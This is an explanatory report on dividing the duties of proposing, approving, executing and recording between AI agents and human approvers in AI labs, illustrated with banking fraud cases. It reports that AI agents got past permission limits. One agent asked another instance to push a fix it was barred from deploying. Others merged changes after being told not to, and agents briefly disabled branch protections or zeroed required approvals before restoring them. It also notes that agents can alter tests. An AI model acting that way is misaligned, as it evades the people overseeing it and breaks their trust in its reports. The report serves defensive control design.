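# Segregation of Duties Between AI Agents and Human Approvers in Frontier AI Labs

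## What segregation of duties means and why AI labs need it

Segregation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one actor can complete it alone and hide the result. It is a rule of internal control, the procedures an organisation uses to guard against error and fraud. Accountants developed it to protect money, and computer scientists adapted it to protect data. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now need a version for code and experiments because AI agents (AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps) do much of that work.

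For example, suppose a researcher at such a lab notices that a filter is removing too many good documents from the next model's training text, and asks an agent to fix it. The agent edits the filter's code and submits the change. A second researcher reads the change and approves it. An automated system then adds it to the lab's shared code and starts training with it, and a log records who submitted the change, who approved it and which version ran.

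That change involves the four duties. The agent proposes it, the second researcher approves it, the automated system executes it and the log records it. The first researcher, who gave the agent its task, is the requester.

Engineers at an AI lab keep their code in a shared codebase and do not normally edit the main copy directly. A person or agent who wants to change it works on a separate copy, often inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an agent can read, change or reach. They then open a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review. Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared codebase, and everyone else's work then builds on it. A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit its data. An evaluation is a test of the model, for example of whether it can write working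 malware. Staff use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so the code that scores the tests is as sensitive as the training code.

### What goes wrong when one actor holds two duties

*Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, a guide for internal auditors from the consultancy BDO, describes the aim as preventing anyone from starting, authorising, completing and hiding a transaction alone. A thief rarely needs all four abilities, so auditors also look at duties in pairs. They call two duties incompatible when one actor should not hold both for the same change, and each of the six possible pairs among these four creates a different weakness.

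In the payment example below, proposing means submitting a supplier's invoice, approving means authorising it, executing means sending the money, and recording means entering the payment in the ledger and comparing the ledger with the bank statement.

| Duties in the same hands | In a payments office | In a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and approve | A clerk submits an invoice from a company the clerk secretly owns, and authorises it. The cashier and the bookkeeper see an ordinary approved bill. | An agent writes a change and passes it. The log shows a normal approval. |
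| Propose and execute | A manager authorises a payment. The clerk swaps in another bank account number before sending it. | An agent obtains approval for one version of the code and runs another. |
| Propose and record | A clerk deletes the ledger entry for a bill the company has already paid, then submits the bill again. | An agent deletes the record of a failed test, then proposes the same change as if it were new. |
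| Approve and execute | A manager authorises and sends a payment that nobody requested. | A reviewer merges and launches a change that nobody proposed. |
| Approve and record | A manager passes an inflated bill in return for a kickback and books the excess under a heading nobody checks. | A reviewer skips the review and writes in the log that the tests passed. |
| Execute and record | A cashier sends money to a private account and enters it as a payment to a real supplier. | The system that launches jobs starts an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. |

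A bookkeeper in a payments office can compare the ledger with the bank's statement, which is an outside record. An AI lab receives no outside record of what its agents did to the training code, so it has to build that second record itself.

An actor can also hold a duty without appearing to. BDO's guide warns that the power to configure a workflow, change an approval path or trigger a bot can create the same weakness as an ordinary access conflict. It also warns that a user with no conflict inside any one system may still control several stages of a process across systems. An agent that has no right to approve anything is still, for practical purposes, an approver if it can edit the file that lists which changes need approval.

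### Where the rule comes from

Bookkeepers separated handling cash from recording it long before there were written standards. The usual American reference today is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, published in 1992 and revised in 2013 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. Under the framework, segregation of duties is a normal part of designing controls, and management should find alternatives where dividing duties is impractical.

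The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gave such frameworks legal weight. Under section 404, the management of a public company is responsible for maintaining adequate controls over financial reporting and must assess them every year. The section does not mention segregation of duties, but auditors look for it because most companies assess themselves against COSO's framework, which includes it. Section 404 covers only financial reporting, so it does not apply to the code that trains a model.

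In computing, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock requiring two keys is safer than a lock requiring one, because different holders can keep the keys, so a single lapse or betrayal isn't enough to open it. They allowed for the holders to be programs as well as people, which makes the principle easier to apply to AI agents than the accounting principle that preceded it.

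David Clark and David Wilson brought the two traditions together in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies worry mostly about secrecy, while businesses worry more about improper changes to their data. In their model, users can alter important data only through certified procedures, the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. They conceded that people who are supposed to check each other can defeat these controls by colluding. One remedy they suggested was to choose at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators cannot count on working together.

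The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes segregation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation that adopts AC-5 identifies and documents the duties it needs to separate, then sets access permissions to support that separation. In its commentary, NIST gives the example of barring staff who administer access rights from also administering audit functions.

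### Neighbouring ideas and kinds of control

Segregation of duties is different from least privilege, the principle that each actor should have only the permissions its task requires, though people often confuse the two. An agent that can only open pull requests and approve them has very few permissions, but it still violates segregation of duties because it can approve its own changes.

The two-person rule requires two people to consent to, or perform, the same act. The standard example is a missile crew, in which two officers must turn their keys together. Both officers may hold the same role, and the rule does not specify who proposes the act or who logs it. In the banking version, called maker-checker, one employee enters a transaction and another confirms it before it takes effect. This separates proposing from approving, but other controls must cover execution and recording. A lab that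 requires one reviewer on every pull request has maker-checker, but whether it has segregation of duties depends on who can merge, who can launch and who can edit the log.

Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control stops a bad change before it takes effect, for example by blocking the merge of an unapproved pull request. A detective control finds the change afterwards, for example by comparing last week's training runs with that week's approvals. Detection works well for changes that people can undo, but it helps much less when a change exposes a model's weights, because the lab cannot recall copies that others have already taken.

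An organisation uses a compensating control when it cannot separate duties, perhaps because only one person on a team understands the system. The control is usually a check after the work is done, such as independent review, exception monitoring or reconciliation, but BDO's examples also include supervisory approval, which can come before the work goes ahead. In the same guide, BDO advises ranking conflicts by risk and asking whether management understands each one, has consciously accepted it and has effective mitigation in place.

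Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Static separation is stricter. It bars an actor from ever holding both roles, so an account that can open pull requests can never approve one, even one that someone else wrote. Dynamic separation lets an actor hold both roles, but not for the same change. Ordinary code review between colleagues is dynamic, since an engineer can review a teammate's work and also submit work to that teammate for review.

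Static separation is easy to audit, because a list of permissions is enough to show whether it holds. Dynamic separation is more flexible but needs a system that remembers who did what to every change, including late edits. A reviewer who adds a small correction to a pull request has become one of its authors. (The American standard for role-based access control uses "dynamic" for a different rule, under which a user may not activate two conflicting roles in the same session. That version would let an actor propose in one session and approve in the next, so it is too weak for the purpose here.)

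### How much of the work agents now do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks even that estimate was somewhat high.

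Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives the same 80% figure in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton also writes that an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, while engineers direct the work and are responsible for final approval. If both shares refer to the same body of code, AI models both propose and execute the changes for at least 30% of it.

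Google reports a similar share. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers then review that code, and that the AI-generated share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025.

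In October 2026, Google reported a different measure, saying that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two figures are compatible, since an agent can write every line of a change that a person steered. The remaining 12% does not measure how many changes went in without approval, because approving a change is separate from helping to make it.

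OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a remark by its president, Greg Brockman, who told a conference in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). He added that it is hard to know what percentage AI does not write. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's Codex agent produces 99.8% of the weekly output tokens (the fragments of text that models generate) inside OpenAI. This figure is more precise and shows heavy use, but it doesn't measure AI's share of the codebase, because it covers the legal, finance and recruiting departments as well as engineering and counts discarded drafts the same as merged ones.

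Agents also run experiments. In an April 2026 project that Anthropic describes, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

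Reports differ on how much AI assistance speeds up labs' overall work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an outside team from METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that models at Anthropic were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders would also find the estimate hard to check, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Labs need to divide duties whatever their pace, because an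 agent that could alter training code, approve the change, run it and write the log could shape the next model unnoticed.

That risk arises before any customer sees a product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and finds that governance of it "appears absent" for the most advanced systems. One of the paper's two main concerns is that a lab might unknowingly use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate AI research. According to Clinton's account, which is the company's own description, at least one lab has since built controls over its agents' code.

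### Three assumptions that agents strain

The traditional rule takes for granted that an actor is one person, that two actors judge independently, and that the approver can keep up.

An employee account usually corresponds to one person, but a lab can run many copies of one model and give each its own account. If one copy proposes a change and another approves it, the log shows two names, and someone has to decide whether the copies count as two actors. When a researcher tells an agent what to write and then approves the result, the log also shows two names, with the agent as author, but the researcher has arguably approved their own change.

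An agent can also ask another agent to do what it isn't permitted to do itself. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that was not permitted to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and, on its own initiative, asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

A second reviewer adds little unless their judgment is independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one bad change in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one bad change in a hundred will get past both, but if they miss the same changes, the rate stays at one in ten. Two copies of a model have the same training, so they may well miss many of the same changes. A human approver who relies on the agent's summary of its own change also loses independence, because the approver is likely to miss whatever the summary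 omits.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. An engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. If half of the increase were padding that nobody had to read, the engineer would still need 18 hours.

Some evidence comes from ordinary software companies. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents significantly increased the code that developers produced but not the software that companies shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on what appears to be the same study, says that review times rose by 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. These firms are not frontier labs, and longer review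 times may reflect a longer queue, harder code or more care. Shorter review times would not be reassuring by themselves either, because approvers can also clear a queue by reading less.

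## How the separation breaks down among people

Banks and courts have detailed records of how segregation of duties fails among people, because the failures were expensive and someone had to explain them. Only some of these failures came from approvers reading less to clear a queue. In other cases, one person held two incompatible duties or knew the checks well enough to time a fraud around them. Sometimes the checkers shared the mistake they were supposed to catch, or were accomplices or subordinates of the person they were checking.

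### Combined duties: Barings

Nick Leeson went to Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of a London merchant bank. He also ran the subsidiary's back office, which confirmed and settled trades and reconciled the firm's records with the exchange's, so he both executed the trades and controlled the record of them.

The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, summarised them for Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1995). Barings' hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995. Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's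 *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

London had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling on the other. That carries little risk because the two positions offset each other. He bet on the direction of Japanese markets instead, and put those trades in an error account numbered 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, explains how he hid the account. In July 1992 he asked a systems consultant to remove it from the daily reports that went to London. He then traded between 88888 and the legitimate accounts, and told the settlement staff to change the prices in the books so that the legitimate accounts showed profits and 88888 took the losses. For 1994 he reported a profit of £28.5 million but lost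 £185 million. Settlement staff who answered to somebody else could have refused to change the prices.

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's dual role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the exchange and bank reconciliations. A regional manager told them that Leeson would stop immediately. Leeson kept all four duties, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had given them up.

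However, the warning was weaker than it looks in summary. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes the same audit as accepting that Leeson "must continue to take an active role" in both offices, because the back office had few experienced staff. The auditors also worried that profits would erode if a competitor hired him. They asked for an experienced person to run the back office, which might have worked as a compensating control, but management replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

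Barings' best chance of catching Leeson earlier was to check his requests for cash. He could falsify the books, but he still had to pay the exchange deposits on his real positions, and most of that money came from London. Managers there believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. According to Hansard, nobody independently checked the requests or tried to match them to a known trading position. An inquiry report quoted by The Independent concluded that Barings should have investigated the requests from June 1994 onwards, and could probably still have averted collapse up to February 1995. The reported profits were also suspicious, because a trade with almost no risk should not have earned so much.

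### Defeated checks: Société Générale

Société Générale did separate trading from settlement. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, had previously worked in its middle office, which records trades and runs the first checks on them, so he knew what the staff there looked for and when. By 18 January 2008 he had built up an unauthorised €49 billion bet that European share indexes would rise. The bank lost €6.4 billion unwinding it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting €1.5 billion of hidden profit from 2007. These figures come from *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's own investigators.

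Kerviel hid the real positions behind fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. The investigators counted 947, and most had some feature that postponed the check:

- Some had a start date far in the future. The bank sought confirmation from the other party only a few days before that date.
- Some named another company in the group as the other party. The bank did not confirm those trades, and reconciled them only once a month.
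- Some named a placeholder such as "pending", which staff legitimately used while the details of a new client were missing.

He cancelled each trade before it was due to be checked and replaced it with another. He also booked at least nine false adjustments to the value of his portfolio, which the bank examined only at the end of the month.

The checks still produced warnings. The investigators defined an alert as any email exchange that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 between June 2006 and January 2008. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and 10 had no established link.

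| What staff were checking | Alerts | How they dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Blamed recurring recording problems, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Trade details, and trading records against settlement records | 16 | Followed procedure but did not test his explanations or tell their superiors |
| Trading records against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; superiors who heard of the problem did not react |
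| Large movements in account balances | 7 | Confirmed only that management data explained the balances |
| Trades between group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and clearing | 4 | Accepted a correction, or an email promising to cancel the trade |
| Exposure to individual counterparties | 2 | Passed the alert to a support team, which did not try to understand his answer |
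| Brokers' commissions | 1 | Checked that the sums matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Kept asking, which exposed the fraud |

Control staff rarely broke the bank's procedures. Their job was to clear discrepancies, and cancelling a fictitious trade cleared the discrepancy it had caused. When they wanted an explanation, they usually asked Kerviel, who lied and on seven occasions supplied forged emails. He also varied his methods, so that he seldom had to answer the same person twice.

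On 9 January, Kerviel cancelled eight fictitious trades. The accounting department had received its copy of the data the day before, so it still counted them when it calculated how much capital the bank needed. The result was far too high, which led to the alert that exposed him. Staff asked about the result for several days without understanding the answers, and Kerviel changed his account of who the other party was. Over the weekend, a manager had someone telephone the supposed counterparty and learned that the trades did not exist. Kerviel had satisfied every check that relied on his own records or word, but he could not control another department's copy of the data or what another bank said when asked.

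Adding up the alerts for each trader might have exposed him sooner, but each team saw only its own alerts. The total of 74 was counted in hindsight, though, and its significance depends on how many alerts an honest trader with the same volume of business would have caused. His earnings were a clearer warning. He declared €25 million from trading for the bank's own account in 2007, and the investigators could trace only about €3 million of it to legitimate activity. Supervision had also lapsed. His desk had no manager for two and a half months in early 2007, and in March he validated the earnings of his own main portfolio.

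A bank that investigates itself has reason to stress the culprit's cunning. In 2016 a French appeal court cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

### Shared error: Citibank and Revlon

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrator of a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described how this happened in his February 2021 opinion.

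For such a payment, Citibank added a third person, an approver, to the usual maker and checker. The simplest way to make this payment in the bank's software was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account, so that only the interest left the bank. Diverting the principal required filling in three fields. The maker filled in one, and the checker and the approver also believed that one was enough. The approver's email noted that the principal was going to the internal account.

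On paper the three were reasonably independent. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. None of them stood to gain from the mistake, and Furman's account gives no sign that the reviewers approved the payment without checking it. Each found that the screen matched what they thought it should show. Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped unless one of them had also consulted the instructions, which listed all three fields.

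The software displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank, but not how much. Staff expected some money to leave, so the warning did not reveal their mistake. The total was about 115 times the intended payment. Had it been shown, an approver who knew only that the interest came to $7.8 million could have spotted the error without understanding the software. Staff found the error the next day, after the money had gone.

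Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it. Furman ruled that they could keep the money, partly because it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that a bank like Citibank had made such a mistake. The appeal court vacated that decision in September 2022 (*2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022). The court reasoned that Revlon's debt was not yet due and that the transfer was odd enough to put the lenders on notice. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money and did not change Furman's account of the three approvals.

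### Rubber-stamping: robo-signing

In roughly half of American states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's home must go to court. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swore that they personally knew the facts. The employee was supposed to check the company's claim before it reached a judge.

In 2010 it emerged that many of these employees had not read what they signed. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had about one minute for each, which is too short to compare a borrower's payment history with the sum claimed. A Wells Fargo employee testified to signing as many as 500 a day, a slightly higher rate.

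A notary was supposed to provide a further check by witnessing the signature and certifying that the signer had sworn to the contents. Stephan acknowledged that he did not sign in front of a notary. Each affidavit therefore reached the court with evidence of two checks that had not taken place.

The practice lasted partly because most of the affidavits supported claims that were broadly true. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators found serious weaknesses in how 14 mortgage companies prepared documents, but also found that the borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. When nearly every case deserves approval, a person who approves everything is nearly always right, so neither the signer nor the employer gets much feedback that the check no longer protects borrowers whose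 payments the company recorded wrongly.

Anyone at GMAC could have calculated the number of signatures per working hour without opening a file. The number of affidavits that signers sent back for correction would also have been informative. The company had an explicit warning in 2006, when a Florida court sanctioned it over the same practice. A Maine judge who ruled in 2010 that one of Stephan's affidavits was a bad-faith filing noted the earlier sanction. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

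### Collusion and management override

Separating two duties forces a thief to find a willing accomplice and risk exposure by asking. The separation offers no protection once the second person agrees, and the fraud then looks better documented than if one person had acted alone, because the log contains a genuine approval.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. In the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, which covers 1,921 cases, the median loss was about $75,000 when one person acted alone and more than $300,000 when three or more acted together. Collusion probably explains only part of that gap, because large thefts may need more people and the survey covers only detected frauds.

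The same edition found that 43% of the frauds were detected through a tip, most often from an employee, compared with 14% through internal audit and 13% through management review. These figures cover all the frauds, not only the collusive ones. They still suggest why a safe reporting channel matters when the people who operate a check may be colluding, since someone outside the group then has to notice the problem and report it.

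People can also defeat a check together without agreeing to do so. Société Générale's investigators found "indications of internal collusion" by Kerviel's trading assistant, who belonged to the independent operations division and was supposed to provide a first check on him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and seven abnormally large valuation adjustments. When another team asked about a discrepancy, the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. The investigators could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts, where Kerviel was the only defendant at the 2010 trial. The assistant may have been deceived, but the other team still received Kerviel's explanation from someone who appeared to be independent of him.

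In management override, a senior person instructs subordinates to skip a control or record something false, and they comply because that person decides their pay and whether they keep their jobs. The standard example is the telephone company WorldCom. Its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had accounting staff reclassify ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made the company look profitable. Several people handled the entries and some objected, but all ultimately reported to Sullivan. Internal auditors uncovered $3.8 billion of these entries in 2002. Many were large round sums with no supporting documents, and a reviewer who was free to ask questions would have noticed either feature.

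Sullivan asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone the review. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, who did not work for Sullivan. Dividing the bookkeeping among more of Sullivan's staff would not have provided a check independent of him. In the fraud examiners' 2024 survey, override of existing controls was the main weakness in 19% of cases, and a lack of controls was the main weakness in 32%. The median loss was about $500,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $60,000 when an ordinary employee did.

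### Not looking and not being independent

In most of these failures, the second person either did not look or was not independent. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the approver would have caught the problem by making an honest effort with the information and authority they had. GMAC's signers could have opened the loan files, and Barings' managers in London could have asked which trades the money was for, but neither group did. Citibank's reviewers did look, but they shared the maker's false belief. WorldCom's bookkeepers could see that the entries were wrong but had little power to stop them. At Barings, the settlement staff took orders from Leeson, the trader whose work they were recording.

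Société Générale's control staff had both problems. Unlike GMAC's signers, they noticed the discrepancies, but they relied on Kerviel to explain them and seldom looked further.

The remedies also differ. An approver who does not look at the items needs fewer of them, more time and some consequence for missing a bad one. An approver who is not independent needs another source of information or a different boss, which extra time will not provide. Adding another approver after a failure, as organisations often do, may not help. Citibank already had three people on the payment, and a fourth who had learned the software the same way would probably have approved it too.

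## Assigning the duties in a lab and choosing where a human must approve

A lab has to decide what each approval is for before deciding how many to require. The designer of the controls can work in four steps: list the changes that agents can make, name who holds each duty, mark the pairs of duties that are incompatible, and set an approval rule for each kind of change.

### From a list of changes to an approval rule

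A lab should base its list of agents' duties on the agents' credentials (the accounts, keys and permissions they use), because written instructions do not reliably limit what agents do. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up where coding agents acted through the accounts of a three-person engineering team. One agent merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents to read, but software fully enforced only three of them.

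The list also has to cover what an agent can get other agents to do. Clinton learned this from the incident-response agent that asked another Claude instance to push its fix, and now recommends drawing the boundary around an agent's access and actions.

For each change on the list, the designer names the person, team or system that proposes, approves, executes and records it. An account name is not enough, because a person and an agent may use the same account. In the two weeks after Bashi AI began enforcing its approval rule without exceptions, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main codebase, each with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, had personally made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

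The designer then marks any pair of incompatible duties held by the same actor, including duties the actor holds indirectly by being able to change a setting. The lab can reassign one of the duties to another actor or, if that isn't possible, add a compensating control.

The approval rule depends on how much harm a change could do, how easily the lab could reverse it, and how soon an error would show. These combine roughly as follows:

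total harm ≈ (harm per day × days until someone notices and reverses the change) + harm that nobody can reverse

An error that does little harm each day can therefore do a lot of damage if it stays hidden. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. A fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 contained a bug that locked up servers only under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage in November. Microsoft could have withdrawn it at any time if it had known something was wrong.

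Three levels of approval follow from this:

- An automated reviewer may approve a change that could do little harm, that the lab can reverse quickly and whose errors would show within days. People check a sample afterwards.
- One independent person must approve a change that fails any of those conditions.
- Two independent people, at least one of them from outside the team that wants the change, must approve anything that could weaken the controls on other changes.

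People should assign each kind of change to a risk level in advance. The level determines who must approve the change, so an agent that rated the risk of its own change would be choosing its own approver.

### Four changes worked through

| | Documentation fix | Edit to training code | Change to an agent's own permissions | Change to the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Correct a command in a setup guide | Loosen the filter that selects training text | Let an agent launch jobs as well as propose code | Stop alerts about one kind of file access |
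| Proposes | Agent and requester | Agent and requester | A person, never the agent | An engineer on the monitoring team |
| Approves | Automated reviewer | A researcher who knows the code and is not the requester | Two people other than the proposer, one of them from security | Two people other than the proposer, one from outside the monitoring team |
| Executes | Merge system | Job launcher that runs only the approved version | Access system that no agent can administer | Deployment system that the monitored agents cannot reach |
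| Records | History of the codebase | Launch log that neither the agent nor the research team can edit | Log kept by a team that does not administer access | Log stored outside the monitoring system |
| Pair to watch | Propose and approve, if one model does both | Propose and execute | Propose and approve | Execute and record |
| Possible harm | A confused reader | A flawed model or a wasted run | Whatever the agent does with the new permission | Whatever now goes unseen |
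| Reversing it | Minutes | Easy before the run, expensive after it | The setting is easy to restore, but the agent's actions may not be | The setting is easy to restore, but the missing records are not |
| Error shows | Within days | After weeks or months | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |
| Approval rule | Automated, with a sample checked | One independent person | Two independent people | Two independent people |

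The lenient rule for documentation should cover only text meant for people, because agents also take instructions from text files. In its customer guidance, Anthropic suggests keeping the automated reviewer's policy in a file called REVIEW.md, which defines what counts as an important finding and what to skip. An edit to that file can look like a documentation fix, but it changes what the reviewer catches.

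In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the documentation for four coding tools. They report that if a pull request alters an approval policy, Cursor's automated approver judges it under the old version of the policy or, failing that, requires a person to approve it. This is a sensible rule, and a lab could apply it to every change to its own approval rules.

Passing tests don't justify skipping human approval for training code. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that the agent may have changed the tests themselves. The approver should therefore see changes to tests separately from changes to the code they test.

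### Why permissions and monitoring need the strictest rule

A mistake in a setup guide affects the people who read it, while a mistake in an agent's permissions affects everything the agent does afterwards. A mistake in the monitoring system delays the discovery of other mistakes. Any of these edits could be a single line, so the size of an edit is a poor measure of its risk.

Bashi AI's records show how little time such a change needs. On 25 September, an agent switched off the rule that bound administrators. It and its helpers merged nine unapproved pull requests before restoring the rule a little over two hours later. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Anyone who inspected the settings that evening would have found them in order. Manji could reconstruct these events because the agents'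 transcripts had survived. Agents had made every change to the protection settings that the transcripts recorded.

An agent should never be able to grant itself permissions. In *L3M* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, an agent can pass permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. The approvers also have to be people, because agents can get round a ban on self-approval by routing requests through each other, according to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). No single team should control both an agent's permissions and the record of their use, for the same reason that NIST separates the staff who administer access from those who administer audit.

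Requiring approval can cause delays in an emergency, when someone may need to change permissions at once. Bashi AI allowed exceptions during a security problem that week. Seventeen merges into protected parts of the codebase, including the one on 29 September, bypassed the approval rule. The team approved 13 of them afterwards but never approved the other four. An emergency route needs a deadline for later approval and a named person who reverses the change if it isn't approved in time.

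### Who counts as the proposer

Coding tools differ in whose name they put on an agent's work. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's Copilot agent records itself as the author of a change and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Anthropic's Claude Code posts its replies in review discussions under the user's own account, labeled in the text as written by an agent. A lab therefore cannot simply read the proposer's name from the record and has to decide for itself who counts as the proposer.

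Both the agent and the requester should count as proposers, because the agent decided how to make the change and the requester initiated it. Anyone who edits the change before approval also counts as a proposer. If an agent delegates part of the work to other agents, the person who started the chain is the requester for all of it. If an agent works from a standing instruction, the requester is whoever set up that instruction. GitHub already treats automated tasks this way. It attributes their pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them.

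Shared agents are harder to classify. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that in a large share of the company's sessions several people steer the same piece of work. One person might ask Claude Tag for a first version of a feature, which a designer then adjusts and an engineer finishes. Everyone whose instructions shaped the change is then a requester, so the approver has to be someone who gave no instructions. A small team may need an approver from another team.

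### Can the requester approve the agent's work?

Someone who thinks that the requester can be an independent approver might argue as follows:

1. The requester did not write the change.
2. A person who did not write a change can examine it independently.
3. An approval rule asks only for an independent examination.

If all three premises were true, one engineer could direct an agent and approve its work without breaking segregation of duties.

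Whether the first premise is true depends on the request. The researcher's earlier request to fix a training filter that was removing too many good documents was vague. The agent has to work out why this happens and choose a remedy, so the researcher is reviewing someone else's solution and may well find a bug in it. If the researcher instead tells the agent to lower the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the researcher is effectively the author of the change, and the agent only types it. Reviewing that change can confirm only that the agent followed the instruction.

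The second premise is weaker than it looks, even for the vague request. Citibank's reviewers had not typed the payment, but they shared the maker's false belief about it. Here the researcher believes the discarded documents are good and instructed the agent on that basis. But the filter may have discarded them because they contained answers to the lab's own evaluation questions. The agent could write flawless code to let them through, and the researcher would probably approve it. A vague request also leaves the researcher with no definite result to check the change against, so it is tempting to rely on the agent's explanation.

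The third premise fails for both requests. An approver should also question whether anyone should make the change at all, and stop a requester who is mistaken or dishonest. An engineer who wanted to plant a back door in training code used to need a colleague's approval, but if requesters can approve code they asked an agent to write, that engineer needs only an agent that will write it.

So the requester's approval is a check on the agent but not on the requester, and it is a better check when the request was vague. A second person therefore has to approve anything above the lowest level of risk.

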